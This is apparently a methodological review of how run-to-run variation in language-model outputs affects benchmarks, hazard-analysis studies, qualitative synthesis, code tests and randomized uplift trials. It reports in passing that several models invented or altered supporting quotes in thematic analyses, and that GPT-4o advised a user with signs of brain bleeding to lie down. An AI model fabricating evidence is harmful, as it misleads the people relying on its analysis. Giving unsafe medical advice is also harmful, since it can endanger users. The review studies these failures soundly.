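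*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation (2026)* shows that variation was concentrated in some tasks. The score on the median task hardly changed between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard deviation was 0.35 on the tasks that did vary. Of 24 tasks that agents passed at least once in five runs, they passed only 12 in all five.

The same experiment compared the repeated runs with previously recorded scores. Every model's scores fell on tasks it had passed in the recorded run but did not pass reliably when repeated, while scores tended to rise on tasks the recorded run had failed. These changes nearly cancelled out in the total. They would not cancel out if a researcher built a study around tasks the AI had already done well, because some of those successes would have been lucky.

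### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) summarises how much of the variation in single-run results comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σb² / (σb² + σw²)

Here σb² is the variance between tasks' average scores and σw² is the run variance. An ICC of 1 means every run of a task gives the same result. When the ICC is near 0, a single result is almost no help in telling which tasks are harder for the agent.

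In the coding experiment, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in one scaffold, so a single pass-or-fail result had a variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs over 500 tasks implies a run variance of about 0.113, which is half the total variance, so the ICC is about 0.5. In a study with 20 such tasks, the choice of tasks and random variation between runs would add about the same amount of error, for a combined standard deviation of 10.6 points.

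Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICC with 64 runs per question. GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.30 on the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 0.74 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Attempts that took more than two minutes counted as failures, so some of the variation may reflect slow responses rather than different answers.

ICC estimates from a few runs tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC was 0.43 with two runs and fell steadily to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate σb², the variance between tasks, from the variance of the tasks' average scores. An average of two runs still varies a good deal by chance, and their formula counts that variation as a difference between tasks. A small study that repeats each task two or three times and uses the same formula will make the model look more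 consistent than it is.

### Whether stronger models vary less

Several of these papers suggest that better models vary less between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues infer this from Devstral-2's narrower gap between pass^5 and pass@5. When Atil and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts, more accurate models gave the same answer more often. If this held generally, run variance would become a smaller problem for studies of AI-assisted work as models improve.

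Better models often vary less between runs, but some improvements increase the variance. Run variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a model passes a task, so it is greatest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. Improving from 50 to 95 percent on a task therefore makes a model's results steadier, but improving from 5 to 50 percent makes them less steady.

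Both changes occur in the GAIA results. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 22.7 percent with GPT-4o to 62.3 percent with GPT-5, and the published figures imply that run variance fell from about 0.08 to 0.05. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 6.6 to 44.2 percent, and run variance rose from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o's results had varied less between runs because it nearly always failed. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as more consistent on that level too, because its ICC was 0.63, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o. But its ICC was higher only because the questions differed much more in how often GPT-5 solved them than in how often GPT-4o did.

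On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the most accurate of eight models and had the lowest ICC, 0.50.

Models from the second half of 2026 don't follow a simple pattern either. The table gives results from *FinancialAuditBench*, with run variance calculated as pass@1 minus pass^2.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^8 | Run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
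| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest success rate and varied least. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate, but Astra was less dependable. *One Success Isn't Reliability (2026)*, which tested business tasks 20 times each, found instead that Astra was more dependable than Sol. Astra's estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 47 percent, and Sol's was 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same success rate as Astra on single attempts (59 and 58 percent), but its chance of 20 successes in a row was only 25 percent. Equally accurate models therefore differ in consistency, and a model's consistency on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its consistency on another.

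*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven recent models five times each on 100 coding tasks that award partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, but had the steadiest overall score, at ±0.4. If its results varied independently from task to task, the overall score would normally move by about 1.7 points, so its steadiness across these five runs was probably partly luck. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs.

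Variation between runs persists partly because of how researchers choose tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that are difficult for current models, as benchmark designers usually do once older tests become too easy. Researchers who study AI-assisted work have a similar reason to avoid tasks that a model always or never completes, since a comparison on those would be uninteresting. As long as they choose tasks that models complete only some of the time, run variance will not disappear as models improve. It will probably keep shrinking on routine work that models already do well. None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2.

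### Runs without a user

All the experiments in this section test models alone, without participants. They measure how much a model's output varies, whereas a trial with participants measures finished work, which also depends on how people use the output.

A person using a model can reduce the variation in results. An analyst who can tell a good forecast from a poor one can ask for another when the first is poor and keep the better one. This moves the analyst's success rate from pass@1, the rate for accepting the first reply, towards pass@k. A person can also add variation by wording the request differently. In Nicholson's experiment, small changes in wording at temperature 0 raised the fraction of distinct texts from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini.

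The 7.5 points for a 20-task test should therefore not be used directly in a sample-size calculation for a trial with 20 people. The calculation for the sales trial would require the variance between runs in the analysts' finished forecasts, which none of these experiments measured.

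## Small studies that compare a few AI outputs with human work

In many small studies, the researchers prompt the model themselves rather than recruiting people to use it. They compare the result with an expert's work, often on one or two cases and with one output per prompt. Hazard analysis is a useful example because much of the work is writing long lists, which a chatbot can do in minutes.

In a hazard analysis, safety engineers work out in advance how a system could cause harm. One widely used method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has five steps. Analysts define the accidents they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, work out what could cause them, and write safety requirements. An unsafe control action is a command that causes danger because it is missing, unneeded, badly timed or the wrong length. For a car's automatic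 emergency brake, examples include braking too late and braking with no obstacle ahead.

### Three ways of working with ChatGPT

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse an emergency brake and a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to the available supply. For comparison, they took analyses of both systems that other experts had already published. They tried three workflows:

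- **Single request:** they asked ChatGPT for the whole analysis at once.
- **Step by step:** they asked about each step in turn but did not review the answers.
- **Expert review:** experts corrected and extended each answer before asking the next question.

Qi and colleagues reported one analysis per workflow for each system, six in total. The published analysis of the brake lists four unsafe control actions for the braking command. The single-request workflow found two of them, and the expert-review workflow found all four. According to the main text, the step-by-step workflow also found all four, but the appendix lists matches for only three. Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT is inadequate without experts, and that the expert-review workflow worked best and may outperform human experts alone.

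The appendix also contains what amounts to a small rerun. The step-by-step and expert-review workflows began with the same question about the brake, word for word, and ChatGPT listed five dangers each time. Four were roughly the same: needless braking, missed obstacles, malfunctions and drivers who rely on the system too much. The fifth was poor performance at high speed or in low light in one reply, and slowing down too abruptly in the other. When the researchers later asked both workflows about the braking module, only one reply mentioned brakes that stay on after the danger has passed. (The earlier conversation differed by then, so that difference may not be pure chance.)

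Chance alone could easily produce a ranking from outputs like these. If two equally good workflows each had a 75 percent chance of finding each of the four actions, independently of the others, their scores after one run each would differ about two thirds of the time. About one time in five, the scores would differ by two or more, as they did for the single request and expert review.

If ChatGPT were rerun, expert review would probably come out ahead again, because the experts could add whatever ChatGPT had missed. Their additions make it hard to say what ChatGPT contributed. The experts' final list for the electricity system includes the entry "DRM does not provide capacity limits when these have been modified" (DRM is the component that manages demand). ChatGPT's reply lacks this entry, but the published analysis has it word for word, so the experts had probably seen the analysis they were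 trying to match. The same experts also never analysed the systems without ChatGPT, so even many reruns would not show whether it had helped them.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on a related task, writing structured arguments that a system is safe. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something humans had already written. Graydon and Lehman warn that the model may have seen the published human version in its training data, and that small academic examples leave out much of what real safety work requires. They do not list run-to-run variation among the threats to validity.

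### The comparison of prompts

Another part of the same study provides stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues took 38 control actions from diagrams of the electricity system and asked ChatGPT about each one using three different prompts: a plain question, a general template that gave ChatGPT a role and asked for specific answers, and a template built around the parts of an unsafe control action. This produced 114 lists.

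The STPA template gave the highest share of correct entries, but the general template gave more correct entries in total. The last column below gives an estimate, based on the published confidence intervals, of how often a second study of the same size would again reach significance if the true difference were exactly the one measured.

| Comparison | Difference | Chance of a significant repeat |
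|---|---|---|
| Share correct, STPA template against plain question | 9.2 points higher | Over 99% |
| Share correct, STPA template against general template | 6.0 points higher | About 84% |
| Number correct, STPA template against general template | 1.5 fewer per action | About 52% |

One query per action is a reasonable design because unusually good and bad replies partly cancel out over 38 actions. The gain in accuracy over the plain question would very likely recur in a rerun, but the loss of entries might not. Both results come from only one electricity system and one wording of each template.

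### ChatGPT and the water heaters

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) proposed that a human analyst and a chatbot work on a hazard analysis together. In a narrower experiment, they asked ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water hotter than 90 degrees. They kept the first reply to each question and never generated another.

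The two authors, both experienced with STPA, then labelled every word of the replies "correct and useful", "correct but not useful" or "incorrect". No analyst examined the heaters without ChatGPT, so the experiment can show whether the replies contained useful material but not whether analysts did better with ChatGPT.

Fifty of the 78 replies, or 64 percent, contained something correct and useful. Diemert and Weber concluded that the approach is feasible, and that conclusion is safe because a rerun would change individual replies but would be very unlikely to remove the useful material from all of them.

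They also concluded that quality falls as the system becomes more complex, because the share of incorrect words rose from 11 to 17 to 36 percent across the three heaters. Their significance tests treated each word as an independent observation, which is pseudoreplication, since one mistaken sentence adds many incorrect words at once. Readers can use the published averages and standard deviations to redo the comparison, treating each reply as one observation.

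| Heater | Replies | Incorrect words per reply | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 15.5 | 19.7 |
| Moderate | 28 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| Complex | 44 | 41.5 | 42.3 |

The difference between the simple and moderate heaters is 4.3 words with a standard error of 9.3, which is no real evidence of a decline. The difference between the moderate and complex heaters is 21.7 words with a standard error of 7.9 (p ≈ 0.007). This is fairly strong evidence, although the p-value is above the threshold of 0.00167 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests.

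Even this calculation may be too generous. Diemert and Weber described each heater to ChatGPT at the start of a chat session and seem to have asked all their questions about that heater in the same session. If so, an early misunderstanding could have spoiled many later replies, and the experiment compares three conversations rather than 78 separate answers. Only repeating the questions in new sessions would show how much the result depended on those three conversations.

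### The threats that the researchers listed

Both papers have a section on threats to validity. Neither section mentions that the same query might return a different answer.

| Possible source of error | Qi and colleagues | Diemert and Weber |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a query | Absent from the section, though an appendix discusses it | Absent |
| Wording of the prompt | Only one STPA template; tone and politeness might matter | Different queries might produce different outcomes |
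| The person prompting | Absent | Absent |
| The people judging the output | Their background affects what they call correct | Other reviewers might classify the words differently |
| Model version | Only one version of ChatGPT | Only the version of 9 January 2023 |
| Systems studied | Only two | Three, all very simple |

Qi and colleagues knew about the problem but did not connect it to their ranking of workflows. In an appendix remark headed "Irreproducibility", they cite the two different replies about the brake and explain that the model works from probabilities.

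The person prompting matters most in the expert-review workflow, where an expert chooses what to correct and what to ask next. The researchers rated this workflow as needing the most skill. A less experienced team could have been just as lucky with ChatGPT's replies and still produced a worse analysis. Diemert and Weber reduced this problem by building their questions from a template, but they still had to write the descriptions of the heaters. In preliminary tests, ChatGPT brought up other dangers, such as the water freezing, until they added that there were no more dangerous events, a sentence another team might have left out.

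Both teams took more care over the judging. Qi and colleagues had two independent groups of experts check the results, and Diemert and Weber reached an agreement score of 0.89 out of 1 after discussing their classifications. This makes the scores for those particular outputs more trustworthy, but having more raters judge the same output can't show what the next output would have been.

### Hazard analysis in 2026

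Researchers now test more models on more realistic material. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on industrial records of hazard analyses for cars, tested nine frontier models. They wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but were much less reliable at classifying the risks under ISO 26262, a road vehicle safety standard. The benchmark covers only one kind of malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, but a weakness found across nine models is unlikely to come from one bad run.

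Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses LLMs to carry out STPA, then applied it to its own design. The hazards it listed include undisclosed run-to-run variation, which could lead an engineer to rely too heavily on a single run and treat unstable findings as settled. The models' instructions already included a principle about disclosing such variation, so the models did not discover this hazard unaided. Neither of the two lists from 2023 included this threat.

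Tetteh and colleagues compared five sets of instructions by counting how many of eight governance principles, such as keeping an audit log, appeared in the tool's analysis of itself. In an exploratory run, only the fullest instructions produced all eight. When they repeated the comparison at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the pattern disappeared. Two more repeats with other seeds changed the order again.

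| Instructions | Principles found in first repeat | Average of three repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.7 |
| General principles | 2 | 4.3 |
| Principles for safety analysis | 3 | 2.7 |
| General and safety-analysis principles | 2 | 1.7 |
| All of these and the governance principles | 3 | 3.0 |

The published averages and standard deviations imply that in the other two repeats the analysis scored 5 and 6 with the general principles, and 3 and 5 with no instructions. A researcher who saw only the first repeat would have concluded that general principles make the analysis much worse. In each of the other two, the analysis scored at least as high with the principles as with no instructions.

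Larger differences held up. Tetteh and colleagues also ran four models three times each on an emergency brake. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 152 unsafe control actions with a standard deviation of 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 112 every time. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 63 and Llama 3.3 averaged 53, with standard deviations of about 6 and 5. Almost any single run would have put Claude first and Gemini second, but the order of the other two is uncertain. (A longer list isn't necessarily a better one, and no practising safety engineers scored these.)

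The models' four lists also shared their central content. Each named 7 to 13 kinds of loss that a faulty brake could cause, and all included injury, property damage, environmental harm and breaches of regulations.

### One synthesis prompt, thirty runs

Qualitative researchers often read interview transcripts and group what people said into themes. In spring 2025, a workshop organiser had participants give GPT-4o the same data and the same carefully vetted prompt. The original account is the organiser's own website post, *What happens when you run the same AI qualitative research synthesis prompt*. The organiser is probably the consultant Llewyn Paine, since a discount code in the post begins with "PAINE".

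The number of themes ranged from 5 to 18 across 30 runs, with a median of 10.5. The themes matched human-generated ones fairly well, with some notable differences. But every participant found supporting quotes that the model had altered or made up, and one said that checking the output took more work than doing the analysis.

Suppose a researcher had run the prompt once and compared the result with that of human coders who had found ten themes. A median of 10.5 means that half the runs produced ten themes or fewer and half produced eleven or more, so the researcher would have had an even chance of reporting that the model found more themes than the humans. Two researchers who each ran the prompt once would have disagreed on that point about half the time.

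Which output the researchers happened to get would also have affected how complete the analysis looked. If each of the model's themes could match only one human theme, the shortest list could have covered at most half of the human themes, while the longest could have covered all of them. A short list might still be good if its themes were broader. Counting themes can't show whether it is good, and neither can comparing it with the human coders' list, because another team might have divided the same interviews differently. The workshop participants questioned whether agreement with human themes was the right test.

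The organiser later held more workshops with other models. *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times* summarises the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. All four produced plausible themes but also invented quotes or attributed them to the wrong people. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the results don't show how often current models make these errors.

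### Existence claims and comparative claims

The finding about false quotes is much more reliable than any comparison of theme counts would have been. One verified case proves that GPT-4o can invent a quote, even if it invents none in later runs. Similarly, Qi and colleagues needed only one output to show that ChatGPT can miss a danger that experts had listed, or suggest one they had not listed.

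More runs are useful for finding errors that occur only sometimes. If an error appears in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An error that occurs in 20 percent of runs has an 89 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. Showing that an error never occurs is much harder. Even after thirty runs without the error, its true rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

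The workshop also provides evidence of how often false quotes occur. If each of 30 participants checked a separate run and all of them found false quotes, the same reasoning puts the share of affected runs at 90 percent or more, again with 95 percent confidence. This estimate applies only to this prompt, this dataset and the version of GPT-4o used at the time.

A comparison, such as whether one prompt produces more themes than another, depends on two averages, and a single run is a poor estimate of either. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped, a range of 13 themes over 30 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3.2. The difference between one run of each prompt would then have a standard deviation of 4.5 themes, so even a gap of eight could be due to chance. A researcher would need about 18 runs of each prompt to detect a true difference of three themes with 80 percent power. Detecting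 a difference of one theme would take about 160 runs of each.

Repeated runs do not help if nobody recognises the errors in them. In *Proud consultant moment*, a follow-up post from June 2025, the organiser describes running the same prompt and data hundreds of times. New workshop participants still found problems that the organiser had missed.

It is also easy to mistake a fact about one output for evidence of what usually happens. Qi and colleagues had one output from each workflow for each system, so they could report that the single request missed two of the four actions in one output, but not that it generally misses more than the step-by-step workflow.

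### Fifty programs for each task

*Analysis of Code and Test-Code generated by Large Language Models* (Beer, Feix and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, over many runs. Each tool wrote 12 textbook algorithms in Java and Python, 50 times per algorithm in each language. The researchers started afresh each time so that earlier attempts could not influence later ones. No human programmers took part, but the researchers checked the programs with human-written tests.

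ChatGPT's Java programs passed 89 percent of the time and Copilot's 76 percent. In Python, ChatGPT's passed 79 percent of the time and Copilot's 63 percent. With 600 programs per tool and language, gaps this large would almost certainly reappear if the researchers reran the same tools on the same algorithms.

With one program per algorithm, the result would have been much less certain. If all 12 algorithms were equally hard, Copilot would have tied with or beaten ChatGPT in about a quarter of such Java comparisons.

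The pass rates for both tools are probably higher than a programmer would see in practice, because the researchers discarded any program that did not compile or could not run at all and generated another. If one tool produced more of these failures, replacing them also gave it an unfair advantage in the comparison.

Beer and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study to see whether the tools had improved in half a year. ChatGPT's pass rate on six Java algorithms had risen significantly when they counted every program as a separate observation. But it had risen by 70 percentage points on one algorithm, which added about 12 points to the average of the six. When they dropped that algorithm and compared the averages for the other five, the improvement was no longer significant.

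The second test had little chance of finding a significant difference, because with five pairs the smallest p-value that a two-sided sign test can give is 0.0625, even if all five algorithms improve. Fifty runs of each algorithm made the averages precise, but five algorithms were too few to show whether ChatGPT had become better at programming in general.

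## Trials in which participants use the model themselves

A randomized trial in which engineers run their own chatbot sessions can show whether they work better with the chatbot than without it, which can't be learned by comparing a chatbot's list of hazards with an expert's. Variation between the model's runs doesn't bias the trial's estimate of the average effect of having access to the model, but in a small trial that estimate can still be far from the true effect.

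Many trials score each participant as a success or a failure. If 43 percent succeed, the variance of a single result is 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.245. The variance is the same whether 43 percent of people always succeed and the rest always fail, or everyone has a 43 percent chance of success on each run. With success rates near 43 percent and 600 independent results per arm, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two arms extends about 6 percentage points either way. It extends about 19 points with 55 results per arm and about 43 points with ten.

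### Medical advice for 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and chose among five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best option for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

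The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control arm. People in the control arm could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Each arm produced 600 responses. The researchers also tested each model without participants, giving it the full text of every scenario 60 times and asking it the same questions.

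| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right option | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models did alone. In each AI arm, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of responses and chose the right option in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control arm had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that the AI arms had (95 percent interval 1.45 to 2.13) and chose the right option about as often.

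Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out details that the model needed. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

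New replies from the same models would be very unlikely to overturn the result on naming conditions, because each arm contains hundreds of separate conversations and the control arm did significantly better than each of the three AI arms. The choice of scenarios is a bigger worry, because the significance tests treat the 600 responses in an arm as independent, although about 60 of them concern each scenario and many participants gave two. The gap between models alone and people using them is too wide for this to matter, but the finding of no difference in choosing the right option might not hold for other illnesses. All three models are also old by late 2026 standards, though Bean and colleagues caution that better models may not help users more.

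The researchers replaced 98 participants in the trial because a technical fault left them without replies from the model. The results therefore describe access to a model that responds, which is slightly better than the service people actually had.

Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a model did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. If researchers compare doctors with a model working alone, the model's score may be based on only a few cases and a few runs of each. Suppose a model attempts six cases three times each, its lead over the doctors has a standard deviation of 15 points between cases, and its score on a single case has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The average lead then has a standard error of 6.6 points, even if the doctors' average is known exactly. Thousands of extra runs would reduce this only to 6.1 points, while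 doubling the number of cases would reduce it to 4.6.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

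The messages were not identical, so chance may not explain the opposite advice. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of this kind of bleeding. Bean and colleagues treat the case as an example of sensitivity to small changes in wording. That may be right, but with only one reply to each message, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from random variation between runs.

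It would help to send each message 200 times to the same version of GPT-4o, with the original settings and a new session each time, and count how often the reply recommends emergency care. The standard error of each message's percentage would be at most about 3.5 points. The table gives three invented outcomes.

| Emergency advice for the first user's message | Emergency advice for the second user's message | Chance that only the second user gets it |
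|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 90% | 54% |

Here the first user is the one GPT-4o advised to lie down. In the first row, wording explains almost all of the difference between the replies, and a rerun of the trial would probably give each user the same advice as before. In the second row, wording makes no difference, and either user could have received either reply. In the third row, the second message clearly gets the right advice more often, but differences between runs of the same message still account for 73 percent of the variance in the 400 replies.

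If the wording did matter, the researcher could test whether the sudden onset made the difference by adding it to the message that lacked it, removing it from the other, and replaying both. If it did, GPT-4o was responding to a relevant symptom, although its reply to the other user should arguably have included a question about it. If the advice varied just as much with that detail held fixed, describing the headache more carefully would not have made the advice reliable.

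Bean and colleagues describe this pair as an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how often similar users get opposite advice. They have published the trial's data, so a researcher could replay every opening message. Replaying the first message in each of the 600 GPT-4o conversations twenty times would take 12,000 requests. Anyone can replay the Llama 3 messages because that model's weights are public, but replaying the GPT-4o messages depends on whether OpenAI still offers the version from 2024.

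Replaying whole conversations is harder, because a participant's later messages may make no sense after a different reply. The researcher can resend the original conversation up to any point and regenerate the next reply, but can't know what the participant would have typed in response.

### Ten participants and 153

Much smaller trials can still produce large differences between arms. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a task that took several days. Five had internet access and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only internet access.

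On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 and one of the five without it completed every stage. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had done so. A final test confirmed the intended result for only three people with o1 and two without it.

If one fewer person with o1 and one more person without it had succeeded on the first attempt, the arms would have tied. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.52 for the first-attempt results. With five people per arm, the arms must differ by at least four successes to be significant at the 5 percent level. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the arms.

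Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for significance tests, and argue that such tests are the wrong goal for uplift studies. They write that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record what people do at each stage, including their mistakes and how they use the model. For example, volunteers in preliminary work used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none.

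This is a good argument for careful observation. A single volunteer can show that a model can invent a red button, and knowing this may be more useful to a developer than an imprecise average. But differences between people are also the usual reason for recruiting more of them, and observation is subject to chance too. If an important error affects 20 percent of users, there is a 33 percent chance that none of five participants will encounter it. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves suggest at least 100 people in the AI arm for some purposes, and agree that larger studies are more informative.

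*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the research group Active Site studied a similar question with 153 novices. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which arm each participant was in.

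The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2 percent) and five in the other arm (6.6 percent) did, so two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher rate. The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the other arm's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. The trial had nine successes, and precision for a rare outcome depends mainly on that number.

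After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that LLM access would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. These figures are more informative than the main result, but they are still consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. They are most useful as evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025.

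Hong and colleagues also recorded progress through 22 steps, much as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI arm. This suggests that LLMs helped people get further, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

An unlucky reply probably mattered less in this trial than it would in a short one. Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial, so good and bad replies had many chances to balance out. An early mistake could still have sent someone in the wrong direction for days. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but heavier users were not significantly more successful on the one task for which the researchers checked this.

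One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, points out that such trials measure the combination of a model's capability and people's ability to use it. A small effect could therefore mean that the model contains too little relevant knowledge or that novices can't get that knowledge out of it. The trial cost $1.9 million, so researchers are unlikely to repeat it for every new model.

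### Many tasks, few developers

Researchers can get more data from each person by randomizing tasks rather than people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that did this with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent), although the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

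This design compares each developer's AI tasks with the same developer's other tasks, so differences in general speed largely cancel out. It also averages the variation between model runs over about 123 tasks with AI. If this variation changed the time for a single task with a standard deviation of 30 percent, it would add only about 2.7 percentage points to the standard error of the average effect.

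The 246 tasks came from only 16 developers. AI may speed up one person and slow down another, and more tasks from the same 16 people can't show how it would affect a seventeenth. Suppose the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An estimate of the average effect on developers in general then has a standard error of at least 20/√16, or 5 points, even if every developer completes thousands of tasks. An analysis that treats tasks as the only units leaves out this uncertainty, just as an analysis of one shared essay leaves out the variation between essays.

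METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks. Among the original developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). Among the new developers, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time with AI (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

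METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It suspects the true time savings were larger. More participants and tasks narrow the interval but don't correct this kind of bias.

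METR considered giving each developer AI for all tasks or for none. That would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but it could drive away even more developers, and METR notes that this design would have less statistical power. Each developer would contribute times to only one arm, so differences in speed between developers would no longer cancel out.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI. The researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. Using the same task for everyone removes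 differences in difficulty, but the ratio applies only to that task and might be much higher or lower for another script.

### Treatments that change or differ between participants

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies they had organized. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and half had 110 or fewer. A trial of 110 people, split evenly between two arms, has 80 percent power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. With the variances assumed earlier for the invented sales study, that is about six points.

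Several coding trials are about this size. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) lists trials with 24, 95, 96 and about 100 participants, and its own trial had 151. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these programs to new developers, who extended them without AI. The new developers' speed and code quality did not differ significantly between programs written with AI and those written without it. Because the AI-assisted programs came from many developers' own sessions, this comparison was much less exposed to one lucky output than a shared-output design would have been.

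The experts told Paskov and colleagues about nine main challenges, none of which is about run variance. This is understandable, since the ordinary standard error of an own-session trial already includes run variance. Their concerns include models that change without notice during a study. One cybersecurity expert had noticed that the same model was refusing more requests than before, and the expert could no longer access the earlier version.

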